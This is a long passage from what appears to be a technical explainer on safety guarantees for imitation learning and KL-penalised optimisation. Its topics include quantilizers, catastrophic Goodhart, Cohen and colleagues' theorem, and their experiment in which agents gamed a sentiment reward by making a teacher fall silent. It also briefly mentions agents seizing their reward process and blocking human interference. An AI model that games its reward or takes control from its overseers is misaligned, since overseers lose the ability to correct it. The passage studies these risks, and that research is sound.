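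The wrong rule can score very well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driver brakes once every 400 steps, for 20 steps each time, and that the light shows whether she was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when she starts braking and when she stops, so it is right 99.5% of the time. But a car that follows it never starts to brake. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $T = 400$, the quadratic bound is 800, which is more than the largest possible cost, so it does not rule out any outcome.

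De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to what an imitator could see in several simulated tasks and Atari games. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information predicted held-out recordings better but played worse. Driving systems that receive a history of past observations have shown the same pattern. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as a common special case, in which the imitator learns to repeat its last action.

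To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then test which subset works. They either ask the demonstrator about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or let the policies act and compare their rewards. Both methods need information beyond the recordings, as DAgger and GAIL do. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither a demonstrator to question nor a reward, but it requires control over the system's starting state. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where the human was looking, which would lead the system to rely on the pedestrian rather than the dashboard.

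### Situations that nobody recorded

All these guarantees assume that the imitator and the demonstrator act in the same environment and start their trips in the same range of situations. DAgger and GAIL deal with unfamiliar situations that the imitator's own mistakes create, but not with changes in the world. If 1% of the robot's trips now pass a kind of roadworks that appears in no recording, those trips could raise the average cost in the 100-step example by as much as 1. That is ten times the 0.1 that the linear bound allows, and a lower $\varepsilon$ on the old recordings wouldn't reduce it.

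The assumption is fairly mild for a robot that repeats the same deliveries, and engineers can check it by continuing to record. It is much harder to defend in the case Barnett worried about, an opportunity to seize total power, because an error rate measured on recordings doesn't bound what an imitator would do in a situation that none of the recordings contain.

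## Theorems about pursuing a goal while staying close to human behaviour

Many engineers want their agent to earn a proxy reward rather than only copy its operator, and they rely on closeness to human behaviour to limit the damage if the reward is wrong. How much it limits the damage is a mathematical question if we assume that the human model is exact, meaning that the base policy gives every action the operator's true probability. Any failure then comes from the reward or from the method of keeping the agent close to human behaviour, rather than from bad predictions.

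### The best policy under a penalty

Suppose the agent maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times its reverse KL from the operator. With $h(a)$ for the operator's probability of action $a$, its score is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)R(a) - \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

The best policy has the form already used for the robot and the two pedestrians, written here with the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

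$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{h(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a h(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

To see why it is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $R(a) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{h(a)} + \beta\ln Z$, and substitute this into the score. The human probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ scores better than any other policy.

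At the road crossing, the operator drives dangerously with probability 0.001. Suppose a faulty proxy reward gives 1 for dangerous driving and 0 for anything else.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Agent drives dangerously | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |

Halving the weight from 0.2 to 0.1 makes an occasional fault nearly certain. Only the ratio of reward to weight, $R/\beta$, matters, so doubling the reward at a fixed weight has the same effect. A weight that works well for ordinary rewards may therefore give almost no protection once the agent finds a strategy with ten times the reward.

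*GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, compares two outputs under the same optimum. Their relative probability is

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \frac{h(x_1)}{h(x_2)}\,e^{(R(x_1)-R(x_2))/\beta}$$

If the base policy gives both outputs the same probability, the proxy reward alone determines which one the agent favours. Suppose the operator passes a parked scooter on the left as often as on the right, and an error in the map adds 1 to the reward for passing on the right. With $\beta = 0.2$, the agent passes on the right 148 times as often as on the left, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is less than 0.7 nats. The penalty therefore does little to counter errors in the reward when the choice is between actions people take equally often.

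### What a KL budget allows

Engineers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). This makes the penalty work much like a KL budget.

To find out what a budget guarantees, take any event that has probability $p_h$ when the operator drives and $p_a$ when the agent drives. The KL divergence splits into three parts. One compares how often the event happens, another compares how the agent and the operator behave when it happens, and the third compares how they behave when it doesn't. The last two can't be negative, so

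$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human}) \ge p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{p_h} + (1-p_a)\ln\frac{1-p_a}{1-p_h}$$

An agent that keeps the operator's proportions both inside and outside the event makes the two sides equal. The largest $p_a$ that satisfies the inequality is therefore a probability that some policy within the budget really reaches. For an event that happens on one of the operator's trips in a million, the limits are:

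| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability under the agent |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 38% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

These are worst cases, which the agent reaches only if its reward favours the event, but they are much higher than one might expect for an agent that "stays close" to the operator. They depend only weakly on how careful the operator is. If the operator causes the event once in a billion trips instead of once in a million, a budget of 1 nat still lets the agent raise the probability to 5.9%. An event stays impossible under every finite budget only if the operator never causes it, and Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL to other measures.

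*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simpler bound, called Pinsker's inequality, for the probability that a language model gives a hacked answer:

$$p_a \le p_h + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

The bound is easy to compute but loose for rare events. At a divergence of 1 nat, it allows an event's probability to rise by 71 percentage points, and from 2 nats upwards it rules out nothing. The paper distinguishes between limiting how far an agent departs from the base policy and guaranteeing that it behaves correctly. The bound gives a low probability of reward hacking only if the base policy seldom hacks and the divergence is small. If one operator in five exploits some loophole in the reward, an agent that matches the operators perfectly will exploit it 20% of the time.

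A penalty also implies a budget if the proxy reward has a fixed range. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, for example, departing from the operator can raise the average reward by at most 1, so the best policy's divergence is at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is 10 nats, and the probability of our one-in-a-million event could rise to 76%.

### Quantilizers

A KL budget limits an average, so the agent can use all of it on one very unlikely act. Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, instead limits how much more likely each action can become. MIRI introduced it with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

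The cap follows from how a quantilizer samples from the top fraction $q$ of human behaviour. It divides the human probabilities in that fraction by $q$ to make them add up to 1, so its probability of taking any action, $Q(a)$, is at most $h(a)/q$. For a delivery robot with $q = 0.01$, a program could approximate this by sampling 1,000 possible trips from the imitator, scoring them and choosing one at random from the best ten.

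Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Its average under the quantilizer is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{h(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_a h(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the human's. If human traders cause a crash on one day in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that chooses a whole day's trades at once will cause a crash on at most one day in 10,000.

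This quantilizer's KL divergence from the human is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could cause a crash on 38% of days. To guarantee crashes on at most 0.01% of days with a KL limit alone, designers would have to set the limit at about 0.00036 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability could then rise by more than 1.3 percentage points, so the agent could hardly pursue its goal at all. The quantilizer can optimise far more with the same protection against rare disasters, because it can do every time something that people do 1% of the time.

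Taylor also proved that no other policy offers a better guarantee of this kind. Carey restates the result for an agent whose real performance is its proxy reward plus a hidden part the designers left out. The quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. If a policy exceeded the cap for some action, the guarantee would fail if all the hidden harm came from that action.

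Suppose the proxy reward counts minutes saved, and operators do hidden damage equivalent to 0.02 minutes on an average trip. With $q = 0.01$, the robot's hidden damage averages at most 2 minutes. If it saves on average over 2 minutes more than the operators do, it is certain to be an improvement. Reducing $q$ further usually isn't worthwhile. If the minutes saved on human trips follow a bell curve, the best 1% of trips average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the best 0.1% average 3.4. Reducing $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore raises the benefit by about a quarter and the possible damage tenfold.

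The guarantee limits hidden harm but not the loss of hidden benefits. Suppose operators choose equally often between two places to wait. One blocks ambulances and has a hidden value of −100, and the other keeps a path clear for them and has a hidden value of +100, so the average is zero. If the first place scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always waits there and gets a hidden value of −100. Taylor's bound still holds, because the expected harm has only doubled from 50 to 100, but the agent has also lost an expected benefit of 50. Carey proves that if hidden values can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than people do and another less often, and the hidden values could make that exchange arbitrarily bad without changing the human average.

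He also warns about methods that add an imitation score to the reward and then pick the single action with the highest total. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the operator's probability of any exact value is zero, so a method that always picks one value has no limit on its hidden losses. The KL-penalised optimum avoids this problem because it spreads probability over many actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it makes no action more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the operator does. This cap is 148 for $\beta = 0.2$ and 22,026 for $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 100 for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. But training only approximates the optimum, and a policy that is nearly optimal on average may exceed the cap for some rare action.

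### Many choices in a row

An agent whose departure from human behaviour is limited at every step can still depart very far from it over a whole trip. Suppose a delivery robot causes a pile-up only if it leaves the pavement, turns into the car lane and stops there. The human operator takes each of these steps one time in a hundred when she has the opportunity, so she causes a pile-up once in a million trips. If the proxy reward ranks each step highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ at every step takes all three with certainty. It makes each step only a hundred times as likely as it was under the operator, but this makes the pile-up a million times as likely.

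Designers can avoid this by quantilizing whole trips, which limits the pile-up to one trip in 10,000 but makes the agent much weaker. If a trip contains 100 independent decisions and the agent spreads its optimisation evenly over them, the same cap allows each choice to become only about 5% more likely than it was for the operator. Quantilizing each step separately is safe enough if each decision causes harm independently of the others. The robot's scratches then add up, and their expected total rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. To rely on this, designers would have to know in advance that no serious harm depends on a combination of steps.

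A KL limit per step has the same weakness. An allowance of only 0.1 nats per crossing adds up to 10 nats over 100 crossings, which is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%. Risk also accumulates under a fixed penalty. The agent with $\beta = 0.2$ drives dangerously on 13% of crossings, so it has an even chance of doing so at least once on a trip with five crossings.

Even a limit on whole trips weakens if the agent gets a new allowance for each trip. With 1 nat per trip, an event that can reach 9.5% on each of ten independent trips has a 63% chance of happening at least once. If a quantilizer reaches its limit of one in 10,000 on every trip, the chance is also 63% after 10,000 trips, compared with 1% for the operator. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire lifetime as one episode and apply their KL constraint to all of it. Working longer then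 doesn't give the agent any more divergence to use on a disaster. However, the agent has to spread the same few nats over all its useful work, and it can still use them all on a single decision.

### When a tiny divergence buys an enormous reward

All these calculations take the reward's size as given. Kwa and colleagues asked what happens when the proxy reward occasionally contains an extremely large error. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the real value of what the agent does and $X$ is the error. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Their central theorem is that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

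To prove this, Kwa and colleagues choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Rewards above the threshold then add at least $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. In an invented example, the constant $c$ is 10 and the base policy's reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$, so the average reward is 1.5.

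| Threshold $t$ | Base policy exceeds it | Agent exceeds it | Agent's average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.00029 |

The agent in the last row behaves like the base policy on all but one trip in 100,000, yet its average reward is eleven times the base policy's. The formula for the best penalised policy does not apply here because the sum $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. The agent can raise its penalised score without limit, so there is no best policy.

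If the rewards are so large only because of errors, the extra score is worth nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the real value $V$ is light-tailed, its average returns to the base policy's as the divergence goes to zero. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the harm, because the agent still does about as well on average as the person it started from. Its average real value could collapse only if the rare hacks were so harmful that $V$ also had a heavy tail on the bad side.

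The theorem also applies to language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. According to Kwa and colleagues, replacing action probabilities with occupancy measures doesn't help, because the weakness is in KL divergence itself.

### Light tails and independent errors

With light-tailed rewards, a small divergence allows only a small gain. For rewards that follow a bell curve, a divergence of $d$ nats raises the average by at most $\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations, which is 1.4 for 1 nat and 0.14 for 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for the case where the error and the real value are independent and both light-tailed, and the real value has no upper limit. In that case, the real value achieved by the best penalised policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. If both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of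 1, the real value rises by $1/\beta$, which is half the gain in the proxy reward.

It matters a great deal whether the proxy's error is independent of the real value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the real value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the proxy contains an error only when that value is between −1 and 1. The error has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the proxy is unbiased at every level of real value, and neither the real value nor the error has a heavy tail. Yet an agent that selects for very high proxy rewards mostly finds outcomes with ordinary real value and large errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average real value, while a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, the real value stops improving however hard the agent optimises.

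A quantilizer selects outcomes above a reward threshold, as in this example. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same division between heavy and light tails applies to quantilizers, under slightly stronger conditions. With independent heavy-tailed errors, the average real value of the selected outcomes falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises, because a very high reward is most likely due to a very large error alone. A very small $q$ then brings no benefit, although the cap of $1/q$ on hidden harm still holds.

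### How likely the heavy-tailed failure is

The theorem shows that policies with huge rewards and little divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty on divergence is more likely to make both the reward and the divergence very large, which could still produce real value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target. In their informal model, an agent can adjust the quality of its work, how often it hacks and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks raise the average reward in proportion to their size but add little divergence. Once the reward is large, the best way to make room for them within the target is to give up some quality.

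A bounded reward prevents the failure. The bound has to apply to each outcome, because an agent with a limit only on its average reward can reach that limit through a few huge scores while keeping its divergence close to zero. Bounding can introduce new errors, though. A stock-trading agent's profits really are heavy-tailed, and if its designers cut off large values, it will get the same reward whether it loses a thousand dollars or a billion.

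Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 chatbot-generated texts had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The researchers then searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of divergence from the chatbot's original behaviour and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas the theorem describes a large gain for little divergence. They tested only two fairly small reward models and couldn't search every possible text, so other models may differ. In other experiments, real performance has fallen under strong optimisation, which light tails alone don't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors in those experiments depended on the real value.

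Later work also focuses on tails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines which version applies. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, and they give an example of over-optimisation with a heavy-tailed gap. The light-tailed finding is hard to reconcile with Kwa and colleagues' unbiased proxy, which has light tails and still fails. If both results are right, their conditions or their definitions of the effect must differ.

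### Penalising large ratios more heavily

Another response is to replace KL with a measure that reacts more strongly when an agent makes a rare action much more likely. The Rényi divergences are a family of such measures:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,h) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\sum_a h(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

As the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the ordinary KL divergence. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits. Orders in between give limits of intermediate strictness. With a limit of 4.6 nats, the agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to as much as 38% at order 1, 1% at order 2, and 0.01% at infinite order.

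In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 nats to almost nothing between the first and last rows of the table, while the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 18.4. A limit on the order-2 divergence would therefore reject policies that look almost identical to the human under KL.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares KL and Rényi limits in experiments with artificial heavy-tailed errors. Under KL, the real reward rose with the proxy at first, then declined. Under Rényi divergences of higher order, the two rewards moved together more steadily. But the stricter Rényi limits also restrict good actions. For example, if operators take an excellent shortcut on only one trip in a million, an agent with an order-2 limit of 4.6 nats can take it on at most 1% of its own trips.

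## What goes wrong when the human model is only a prediction

A KL budget keeps an agent close to its base policy, which protects people only if the base policy behaves like the human. In practice, the base policy is an imitator that has to guess what the human would do in situations its recordings don't cover. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) shows that a reward-seeking agent can exploit those guesses even if the imitator draws the best possible conclusions from its data.

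### Close to the imitator, far from the human

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that puts a robot and a scooter within two metres of each other if each is within a metre of the same lamp post. Suppose the operator never pushes between two pedestrians, but the imitator predicts that she does so one time in a thousand. The forward KL from the operator to the imitator is $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite reverse KL from the operator.

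The safety promise concerns KL(agent‖human), but behavioural cloning lowers KL(human‖imitator) and a KL budget limits KL(agent‖imitator). Designers can't check KL(agent‖human) directly. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that a learner with only demonstrations can estimate the forward KL from the expert but not the reverse KL, which requires the expert's own probabilities.

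In familiar situations, more recordings slowly reduce the problem. If an imitator has seen $n$ crossings without a dangerous one, it might assign a probability of about $1/n$ to danger at the next one. An agent then needs a KL divergence from the imitator of about $\ln n$ nats to make danger certain, which is 6.9 nats after a thousand crossings and 13.8 after a million. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about unfamiliar situations, where recordings help much less.

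### Human until the snow falls

The imitator in the theorem is an idealised Bayesian predictor. It starts with the universal prior, also used in Christiano's demon argument, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then reweights the programs by how well they predict the human's recorded actions, and its prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

One of these programs drives exactly like the operator until the first snowfall, then does whatever maximises the robot's reward. If the recordings include no snow, this program fits them as well as one that drives like her in all weather, so the imitator can penalise it only for its extra length. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the switching program keeps about a millionth of the plain program's weight, no matter how many snowless days the recordings cover.

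When snow falls, a robot that only samples from the imitator will almost certainly keep driving normally, which fits Cohen and Hutter's view that imitators alone are probably safe. A reward-seeking agent, however, can look for the switch in behaviour and make it more likely. Turning a one-in-a-million possibility into a certainty adds about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator.

### The theorem and its proof

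Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before and happens now, such as the first snowfall. Let $U$ be the function that scores the agent's whole life from 0 to 1, and let $v$ be any target below the highest expected score that the agent could get. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy has an expected score above $v$ and a small divergence from the imitator $\xi$ for the rest of the agent's life. The proof gives the limit

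$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta\ln 2, \qquad \Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(\text{history}))$$

The theorem as printed divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying, so it allows 1.44 nats per bit where the proof needs only 0.69. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search through possible futures, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. $K(U)$ is small if the score adds up rewards, and $K(E)$ is small if the event is easy to describe. The last term is the length of a number the program needs to recognise when its search has found a good enough policy.

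The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the human. Modify it so that, once $E$ has happened, it searches for a policy with an expected score above $v$ and follows that policy. The modified program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer.
2. It therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier recording can change this ratio.
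3. The same is true of every program, so the modified programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of all the weight. After $E$ they all predict the same high-scoring policy. The imitator must then give any series of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that this policy gives it.
4. The logarithm of the ratio between the policy and the imitator is therefore never above $\Delta \ln 2$. KL divergence is the average of that logarithm, so it can't be higher either.

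If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats, which is only 0.00007 nats per action when spread over a million later actions. The agent can also imitate faithfully until $E$ happens, which leaves all 69 nats for afterwards.

The theorem is about reward and not directly about harm. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases in which nearly maximal reward is a bad sign, because an agent might permanently get the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that sets it and preventing people from interfering. They consider it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies of this kind achieve nearly maximal reward permanently. If a harmless policy could do so too, the theorem wouldn't show that the agent chooses the harmful one.

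The theorem gives only an upper limit on the KL needed for near-maximal reward, so a budget below that limit might still prevent it. For the theorem to show that a budget of 10 nats fails, $\Delta$ would have to be 14 bits or less, which is very little for a program that includes a planner. The exact length also depends on the programming language. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that designers need a fairly tight limit on the agent's lifetime KL, which also leaves the agent less room for useful work.

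No computer can run this ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues respond that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. Real neural networks may assign the switching hypothesis much more or much less probability than the ideal imitator would, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

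### Why more recordings barely help

The limit doesn't depend directly on the number of recordings. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new. Once it has snowed, for example, the agent has to wait for something else to happen for the first time, and the remaining new events take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest one in her second month of life.

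They then prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof works because reaching step number $T$ is always a new event, and some large values of $T$ are very easy to describe.

The event could in principle lie in the very distant future, but the agent will reach a fairly simple one sooner, because the step count always reaches a power of two by the time it doubles. Specifying which power takes about 5 bits after a billion steps and 6 bits after a billion billion. A billionfold increase in experience therefore adds only about 0.7 nats to this part of the agent's penalty.

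The last term in $\Delta$ may grow somewhat faster. It describes the target score multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the whole history, which shrinks as the history gets longer. If that probability is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, a nearby power of two takes about 20 bits to specify, and four more bits are enough for a target within 6% of the maximum. For $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, the power of two takes about 30 bits. A history a thousand times longer therefore adds only about 10 bits, or 7 nats.

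Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are not in their enormous datasets. They advise developers not to aim for ideal Bayesian imitation when building a base policy for a goal-seeking agent.

### Total variation fails even with a perfect human model

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, when the base policy is the human's exact policy, the best agent under this limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected reward.

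If the agent gave more probability than the human does to an action that doesn't maximise reward, it could move a little of the excess to one that does. This would raise its expected reward without increasing its total variation distance from the human, so it can't have been the best agent. With a faulty reward for dangerous driving and a distance limit of 0.1, agent B from the earlier road-crossing example is one such best agent.

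A total variation limit also allows actions that the human never takes, which a finite KL budget rules out. To hold the added risk to one in a million, designers would have to set the limit at one in a million, and the agent would then do almost nothing but imitate the human.

### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model, DistilBERT, scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the base policy, so the agent had to stay close to what Mixtral would have written for the teacher.

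The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never improved. They then built a KL budget for the whole conversation into the agent's network. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's proposed probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that amount. Training lasted 6 million steps, with the budget rising gradually over the first half.

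Three agents had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe only agents that had optimised fairly successfully.

The agents drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty exchanges are shorter, so more of them fit in a conversation. If a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and an empty one takes 10, a 250-token conversation can hold five normal exchanges, which score at most 5 in total, or 25 empty ones, which score 12.5.

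Silence is unlikely at first, but once both speakers have been silent a few times, Mixtral predicts more silence, so staying silent adds little KL divergence. Most of the agents' KL divergence therefore came from the first few turns. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could establish mutual silence and also switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget on becoming silent and succeeded only some of the time.

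A 10-nat budget can turn a behaviour that appears in one in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly giving no answer to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was further from the people who produced the text than from Mixtral. This is a judgement, since nobody knows how often such text occurs. Badly formatted transcripts with blank lines might be more common than transcripts of teachers who really were silent.

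The researchers next doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and trained the agents for another 3 million steps. They kept the total KL budget the same, so the average KL available per token fell by half. The 10-nat agent still left about the same share of its turns empty, and the 20-nat agent left a larger share empty, even though the lower average might be expected to make the teacher more like Mixtral. The agent uses KL early in the conversation to establish silence, and a longer conversation then contains more empty turns.

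GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The less optimised teacher won most of the time in every comparison, by margins far larger than the reported uncertainty of about two to five percentage points. No people judged the transcripts.

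The experiment supports the claim that a predictive model allows simple, unhuman behaviour and that an agent can exploit this with little penalty. It did not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward, since silence is simple whatever the reward is. In the theorem, even an elaborate plan has a short description, because a short program can state the goal and search for the best plan. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The experiment produced poor conversation rather than a disaster, and they note that both Mixtral and the training method are too weak to show the full failure.

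### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, in which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to choose. The method adapts an idea from the cautious goal-seeking agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

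In an invented example, three hypotheses about the operator at a crossing have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Action | First | Second | Third | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.860 | 0.80 |
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.05 | 0.120 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Ask the operator | | | | | 0.15 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions and gives dangerous driving a probability of 2%. An agent could make dangerous driving certain with a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from this imitator. The cautious imitator gives dangerous driving a probability of zero because one plausible hypothesis does, so no finite limit on KL divergence allows it.

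A parameter $\alpha$ determines which hypotheses count as plausible. The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If the correct description of the human starts with weight $w$ and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, that description stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$.

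As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Replacing the human's probabilities with lower ones can only increase an agent's KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator})$$

A KL budget relative to the cautious imitator is therefore also a budget relative to the human, which isn't guaranteed with an ordinary imitator. In Cohen and colleagues' words, the principle changes from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This budget still can't do better than a KL budget with a perfect human model, so the weaknesses of such budgets remain.

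The agent must also be allowed not to act. In the example, an agent that always chose for itself would diverge by at least $\ln(1/0.85)$, or 0.16 nats, at each crossing, and by at least 16 nats over 100 crossings. Cohen and colleagues would let the agent stop and ask the human instead, and they suggest scoring unfinished episodes as zero so that it acts whenever its budget allows.

### How much human time the guarantee needs

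The cautious imitator can start without any knowledge of the human and learn while acting. Earlier guarantees, for DAgger and other methods, assume that the task restarts, for example that a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow for an environment that never restarts, so their setting can include disasters that nobody can undo.

They prove that if you cube the imitator's probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. Questions therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, an imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, even though the cubes would add up to only about 2.6 over all time.

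Their small simulation is encouraging. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She varies her choices. Each client wants a particular mixture of recommendations and leaves if they clearly stop matching it. The imitator starts with 531,441 possible descriptions of her behaviour. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request, it asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client left.

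The proven limits are enormously weaker. The limit on the sum of cubes is

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

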